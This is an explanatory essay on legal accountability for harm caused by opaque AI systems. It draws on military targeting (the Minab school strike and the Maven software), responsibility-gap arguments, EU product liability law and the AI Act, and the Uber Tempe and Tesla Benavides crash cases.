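Kwik and Van Engers give the example of a gust of wind that carries a missile into a block of flats beside a military radio station. The wind is the most direct cause, but a court can still hold that the person who launched the missile caused the deaths, if a reasonable person could have foreseen such a result. With an opaque model, investigators may not know what the most direct cause was. It could have been the weather, an operator's setting or something the enemy did. For example, an enemy crew might drape netting over a truck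 to hide it, without foreseeing that the netting would make a drone attack a van nearby.

Physical causation is fairly clear in all these cases, since the van would have been safe if nobody had launched the drone. The dispute is again about foreseeability. If engineers had found that netting causes such errors and had told the commander, a court could more easily blame the commander for accepting the risk.

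Under the doctrine of command responsibility in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, commanders can be guilty of crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than the near certainty required for intent, but the rule requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone cannot commit one. It would apply if a human operator used the drone to murder civilians and the commander ignored it. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, warns against using "command responsibility" for military AI in ways that depart from its meaning in criminal law.

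### The responsibility-gap argument

Philosophers have argued that the problem goes deeper than the wording of statutes. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour.
2. A learning machine's behaviour comes partly from its experience, so neither its makers nor its users can fully foresee or control it.
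3. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of what it does.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers of a truly autonomous weapon are not responsible for choices they could neither predict nor control, especially if they warned its users.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because the weapon chooses its own targets.
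4. The weapon cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Matthias's second premise is true, but it supports the conclusion only if responsibility requires full foresight. Nobody can predict which mistakes a digit-recognition network will make, but its users know its error rate and can decide whether to accept it. A responsibility gap is more plausible when a system operates in conditions where nobody has measured its performance. Sparrow had in mind machines far more independent than a drone that confuses radiators with people. An officer who launches such a drone is more like a gunner firing an inaccurate rocket than like a general whose soldier commits murder.

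### Blaming an earlier decision

The usual answer is that a commander who launches a poorly understood weapon is at fault even before the weapon makes a mistake. Similarly, a Pentagon official told Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. Under revised targeting doctrine from April 2026, commanders are responsible whatever automated tool they use, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

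Looking for fault among the people who developed, reviewed and used a weapon often does identify someone to blame, but perhaps for something much less serious than the harm. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none of them, after concluding that the attack was unintentional. Learned software was not the issue there, so a gap between terrible harm and criminal guilt can exist without it. Learned weapons may widen that gap by spreading small faults among many people. For example, an engineer might leave pictures of heated rooms out of the training data, a reviewer might not ask about them, and a commander might use the weapon somewhat outside the tested conditions, and perhaps none of them would have been reckless.

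### Making states pay

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and a claimant does not normally have to prove anyone's intent. The Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, also makes states liable to pay compensation for violations. These rules still apply when a state buys the software from a company. *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (Tehran Times, 2026) reports that Iran's representative made this point at the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026. Iran is a party to the dispute, but it is right about the law.

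A claimant must prove a violation, and civilian deaths alone do not prove one, because the law tolerates reasonable mistakes. The main question is often whether the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target. Investigators can largely answer this by establishing what people checked, without knowing why a network gave a certain score. Finding a court that can hear the claim is usually harder, because states are generally immune from suits in other states' courts over acts of war, and international courts need the consent of the states involved.

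Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed "war torts", which would compensate victims without requiring a criminal conviction. In her 2016 version, states would pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if nobody acted wilfully. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks. Under this broader version, the family's relatives would only need to show that the state's drone hit the flat, so the network's opacity would hardly matter. The army would also have a financial reason to find the fault.

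A rich state might treat the payments as a cost of careless attacks, and no state has to join such a scheme. But states sometimes pay without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died on the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. Civil law determines whether a manufacturer should also pay for a defective product.

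### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The death tolls differ:

| Source of the figure | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), in March | At least 165 | Many |
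| Minab's prosecutor, in April | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg's investigation | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Iranian state media | – | At least 168 |

The prosecutor's count is the most detailed. According to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), it lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child.

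NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises the fullest account of the causes, by Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former American officials. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as military. Commercial satellite pictures show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and that it had a football pitch by 2018. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. The New York Times reported that targeting staff had used seven-year-old pictures that did not show the school, which is hard to reconcile with the changes visible by 2018.

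The site then went into Maven, the military's targeting software, with other possible targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that pressure to finish the list quickly had shortened the checks. Some staff also relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. The rules did not require a specialist in preventing civilian harm to review the site, and none did.

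Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has reportedly since changed the software to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies. The change suggests that Maven could have performed a check that some of its users thought it already performed. It does not show that the earlier version malfunctioned, since Palantir may have added the check to guard against other people's mistakes.

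The military opened a formal investigation in March. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reports that by October, officials said the investigation had been all but complete for several months, but advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing the inquiry, but the Pentagon describes the inquiry as ongoing.

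A UN investigation found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. But the finding shows that investigators can judge whether a military took enough care without examining how its software works.

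### Stale data, opacity and secrecy

President Trump told Fox News in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened at Minab. Yet much of the cause seems to be known, and the obstacles to establishing the rest need different remedies:

| Obstacle | At Minab | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | The database listed a school as a military site | Recent pictures, dated entries and connected databases |
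| Opacity of the model | The public does not know how Maven ranked the site, or whether this mattered | Stored inputs and tests on altered ones |
| Official secrecy | The Pentagon has not published its findings | Disclosure, or investigators from outside the military |

Of the possible causes, stale data has the strongest public evidence. A simple, readable rule that prioritized Revolutionary Guard sites would also have recommended the school, because the database listed it as a Guard site. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* says that the available reporting does not establish that AI chose the school by itself.

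AI may still have contributed to the strike even if its opacity was not the cause. If staff assumed that Maven checked the age of its data, they had less reason to check it themselves, which is a form of automation bias. Lawfare argues that bad data probably led to the strike, but that AI produces bad results from such data at unprecedented speed and scale. The unpublished report might show whether the relevant part of Maven was opaque or merely sorted database entries.

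### Tracking civilian harm

An investigation of one strike may not reveal a fault that occurs once in 500 strikes. To find such a fault, an army has to collect and compare reports from many strikes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a person or a machine made the decision.

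The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May that much of the American system for doing this had stalled. By the end of September 2025, the department had fully met none of the 11 objectives set in a 2022 plan. A shared database of civilian harm was due to start operating on 1 October 2025, but the Army stopped funding it. Users who tested the database had also found it unusable. The inspectors found no minimum standards for assessing a suspected case, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult.

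They finished their fieldwork in September 2025, so their findings are not evidence about Minab. They concluded that the department "may not comply" with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires, but Just Security, a legal journal, describes the report as revealing a violation. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that the department was complying and needed no new plan.

Later reporting suggests the problem continued into the war. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre shrank from 40 people to nine. Officials said it was not allowed to investigate Minab. By May, American forces in the region had used 13,629 munitions, and their commander knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties. The monitoring group Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents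 in Iran. Some of its reports may be wrong or concern Israeli strikes, but one investigation is too few to show whether software errors follow a pattern.

California barred Waymo from freeways after incidents in which nobody was hurt. The American military has no comparable rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

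### Records for an investigation

Investigators can establish a good deal about an opaque system if its users keep the right records:

- **Inputs:** the pictures, signals and database entries the system used, with their dates and sources.
- **Model version:** an exact copy of the weights and settings, including any random numbers.
- **Outputs:** the scores, rankings and warnings, as the operator saw them.
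- **Human actions:** who opened which evidence, for how long, what they changed and who approved the strike.
- **Orders and limits:** the permitted area and targets, the tested conditions and any legal advice.

With these, investigators could test the causes separately without having to explain the model's weights. For a case like Minab, they could rerun the same version of the software with one entry changed from "military" to "school". If the site disappeared from the list, the stale entry was decisive. If it stayed, the software had ignored the correction or was relying on something else, and engineers would have to look for a fault in the software. The operators' records would show whether anyone had opened a recent picture of the site.

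A lack of storage is unlikely to prevent units from keeping these records. Ukraine's Avengers system can identify 12,000 assets a week, and a one-megabyte picture of each would take up only 12 gigabytes a week. The records also need protection from the people they might incriminate. A unit could immediately send a copy to an independent office, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes.

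The jammed drone is a harder case because it cannot transmit its last picture. Before launch, the army can still store the software version, the orders and the test results, and another drone might film the attack. Investigators could fly a drone with the same software past similar heated rooms and count its mistakes. If it attacked the radiators in 30 of 100 trials, they would have a likely cause and a good reason to keep the other drones away from houses. A court might still acquit the officer who launched the drone, because the trials would not prove what happened in that flat.

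## How does civil law treat harm caused by opaque systems?

Civil courts have a lower standard of proof than criminal courts and can award compensation without finding anyone guilty of a crime, so a victim may be compensated even if an officer is acquitted because nobody can prove what happened inside a drone. The injured person must still normally prove either fault, meaning that somebody was careless, or defect, meaning that a product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. This is difficult when the system is opaque, because much of the evidence is in records that the manufacturer holds and the rest is in model weights that nobody can interpret.

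### A delivery robot under the 1985 rules

Suppose a delivery robot hits a woman crouching on the pavement at dusk to pick up her keys. She breaks her hip, which costs her €30,000 in lost wages and medical bills. The robot's camera captured her clearly, but its recogniser classified her as a loose plastic bag, which the robot is allowed to drive over.

A person harmed by a delivery robot could sue the delivery firm or the manufacturer for negligence. The delivery firm would probably answer that it bought a tested robot and followed the manual, and the manufacturer would probably answer that it tested the robot's recognition system on thousands of pedestrians. The injured person would have to show that a careful company would have done more, without knowing what tests the defendant ran.

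Under the European Union's product liability rules of 1985, she must prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A judge might infer a defect from the fact that the robot drove into someone in plain view. If the manufacturer replied that she had crouched too suddenly for any robot to stop, she would need the robot's records and an expert to interpret them. The 1985 rules give her no right to those records, so her access depends on national procedure. The expert might cost a large part of the €30,000. The manufacturer could also escape liability by showing that the defect probably came from a software update after the sale.

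### The same claim from December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces these rules for products that companies first supply in the EU from 9 December 2026. Robots sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, so two identical robots may be subject to different rules. Private parties generally cannot rely on a directive against each other until national legislation implements it. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had adopted such legislation by June 2026. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December.

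Under the new rules, software is a product whether it runs in a robot or on a server, and companies that develop AI systems count as manufacturers. The woman's claim might go as follows:

1. She presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as a passer-by's video and a hospital report. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the robot's pictures, scores, software version and test results. It can require a form that she can easily understand, and it can keep trade secrets confidential.
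2. If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
3. The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.
4. If the records leave the matter open, she can argue that technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. If she also shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume one.
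5. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such injuries are typical of it. A broken hip is typical of a robot that does not stop for people.

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A robot that drives into a visible person may be a similar case, but the manufacturer would dispute that the malfunction was obvious if the person had moved suddenly.

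The presumption for technical complexity is probably the most useful one when the model is opaque. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain an AI system's characteristics or how they make her case harder to prove. Suppose the disclosed tests show that the robot failed to stop for 1 in 50 crouching people but only 1 in 5,000 standing ones. She could use these figures to argue that a defect was likely, even though nobody can explain why the network took her for a plastic bag. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage, so courts may disagree about how much evidence is enough.

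The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. But it may be no better able than the claimant to explain the network's output, so opacity now hurts its case as well as hers. Other evidence would help it more, such as a log showing that the robot stopped in time and that she fell before it reached her.

It might also argue that its robots injure fewer people than bicycle couriers do, much as Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The directive's test is the safety that the public is entitled to expect, but it is unclear under this test whether a low average injury rate excuses a mistake that people hardly ever make.

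A manufacturer that controls a product's updates can no longer escape liability by showing that an update introduced the defect. However, it can still do so by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could help makers of opaque models, since nobody can list every mistake a network will make. But the preamble states that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. In the present case the defence ought to fail, since a few hundred test pictures of crouching people would have revealed the weakness. It might succeed if the defect appeared only under a rare combination of conditions, at least in countries that do not use their option to restrict the defence.

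Retraining can bring an older robot under the new rules. The preamble treats a substantial modification, including one caused by an update or continuous learning, as a new release of the product. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the robot's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and creates or increases a hazard. Courts will therefore have to decide how much retraining makes a robot a new product, much as lawyers do in weapons reviews.

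Britain may adopt similar rules. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is consulting until 14 January 2027 on treating software and AI systems as products.

### Claims against the firm that used the robot

The directive helps the woman bring a claim against the manufacturer and others in the supply chain. But if the robot misclassified her because the delivery firm had not cleaned its camera, the robot may not be defective, and she would have to prove the firm's carelessness under national law.

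In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for civil claims over harm caused by AI systems. It would have created a rebuttable presumption of causation and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In February 2025 the Commission signalled that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It gave formal notice on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

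Parliament had called in 2020 for a stronger rule, strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. Strict liability means that someone must pay for harm even if nobody was careless. Product liability is also strict, but it requires a defect. In Germany, a car's keeper must generally pay for injuries that the car's operation causes, even if the car was not defective. If a similar rule applied to robots, the woman would only have to prove that the robot hit her and what the injury cost.

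### Logs and the AI Act

A right to evidence is of little use if nobody kept records. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on the safety of AI systems, requires records for systems it classes as high-risk. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, lists developers' duties, including automatic logging, information for the organisations that use the system, and procedures for human oversight. A developer could probably comply with an opaque model, as long as its users knew how to interpret and supervise the outputs.

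These duties were meant to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The amendment that postponed them also moves the requirements for AI in machinery, which would probably include a delivery robot, into separate machinery rules by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

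The delay also weakens the product liability rules. Courts presume that a product is defective if it lacks a logging function that the law requires. The postponed duty will not yet apply to a robot sold in 2027, so the woman could use this presumption only if some other rule required a log.

The AI Act exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If a company sold the same recogniser to a courier firm and an army, the EU's logging duties would eventually cover the courier's robots but not the army's drones.

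### What the logs showed in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

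| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
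| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never determined that she was walking across the road. When it finally detected an emergency, another rule delayed braking for one second. Uber's developers had added that rule because they worried about false alarms.

Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when it detected the emergency, but it would have needed about 27 metres to stop at the hardest braking the software allowed. It could have stopped if it had started braking 2.6 seconds before impact, when it was still about 50 metres away.

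The investigators could explain most of this failure without establishing why the software classified her as a vehicle. They could read the rules about earlier positions and delayed braking, and Uber changed how the software tracked objects and braked in emergencies. They would have learned less from the logs of a fully end-to-end model, which has no separate classifications to record.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. American law bars the agency's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, so at trial the family's lawyers would have had to obtain the records and prove the sequence of events themselves. Uber settled with the victim's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash.

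### How a jury divided the blame in Benavides

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

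In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the death of a bystander in a Model S crash. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技.

The jurors could reach this verdict without an explanation of Autopilot's neural networks because much of the dispute was about what Tesla had led drivers to expect. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the judge's pre-trial opinion cited a 2016 Tesla video with the message that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to be staged.

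Recovered data also helped the plaintiffs. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have a key record of the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs then found it on a chip from the car. Tesla then acknowledged that its servers had held the data. The record allowed the plaintiffs to compare what the software had detected with what the car did. Under the new EU rules, a court would presume a defect if a company disobeyed an order to disclose such a record.

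The verdict is not final. The trial judge upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Three state attorneys general want the appeals court to set aside the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or roughly $130 million. In September the plaintiffs replied that Tesla had misled the driver and that defects in the car had led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), and the court had apparently not ruled by early December.

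Under the EU directive, by contrast, a third party's conduct, such as the driver's, does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective car owes the victims. A company in Tesla's position would have to compensate them in full and then try to recover part of the money from the driver, although it would not usually face punitive damages in Europe.

### Why these rules are hard to apply in war

Civil law can thus compensate people without anyone explaining the model, but each way of doing so meets an obstacle in war:

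| Legal device | What the injured person has to show | Obstacle in war |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability without a defect | That the machine caused the harm | States would have to agree to pay, even for lawful attacks |
| Presumed defect or causation | That a defect or causal link is likely, or that the company withheld evidence | Courts can seldom order an army to disclose its records |
| Compulsory logs | What the records reveal | The army controls them, and the strike may destroy some |

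Even the idea of a defect is hard to transfer from civilian products to weapons. A pedestrian is entitled to expect that a delivery robot will not run into her, but the law of war tolerates some civilian harm in attacks on military targets. A weapon that kills civilians near its target may have worked as its designers intended. A court could more easily find a defect in a drone that mistakes radiators for people, if the victims could get their case heard.

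Suing the manufacturer may not solve that problem. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, relatives of the dead sued the United States and companies involved in building the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court rejected their claims because federal law shields the government from suits over combat, and the court extended this protection to the companies.

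The International Criminal Court also cannot use presumptions against the defendant in war-crimes trials, because its statute gives the accused the right not to have the burden of proof reversed.

Compulsory logs are the easiest of these measures to adopt, because an army can require them in its contracts without waiting for a treaty. It is harder to arrange for independent investigators to examine them. Uber gave its data to an independent agency, but an outside investigator of a military strike would need classified records that few governments would willingly hand over.
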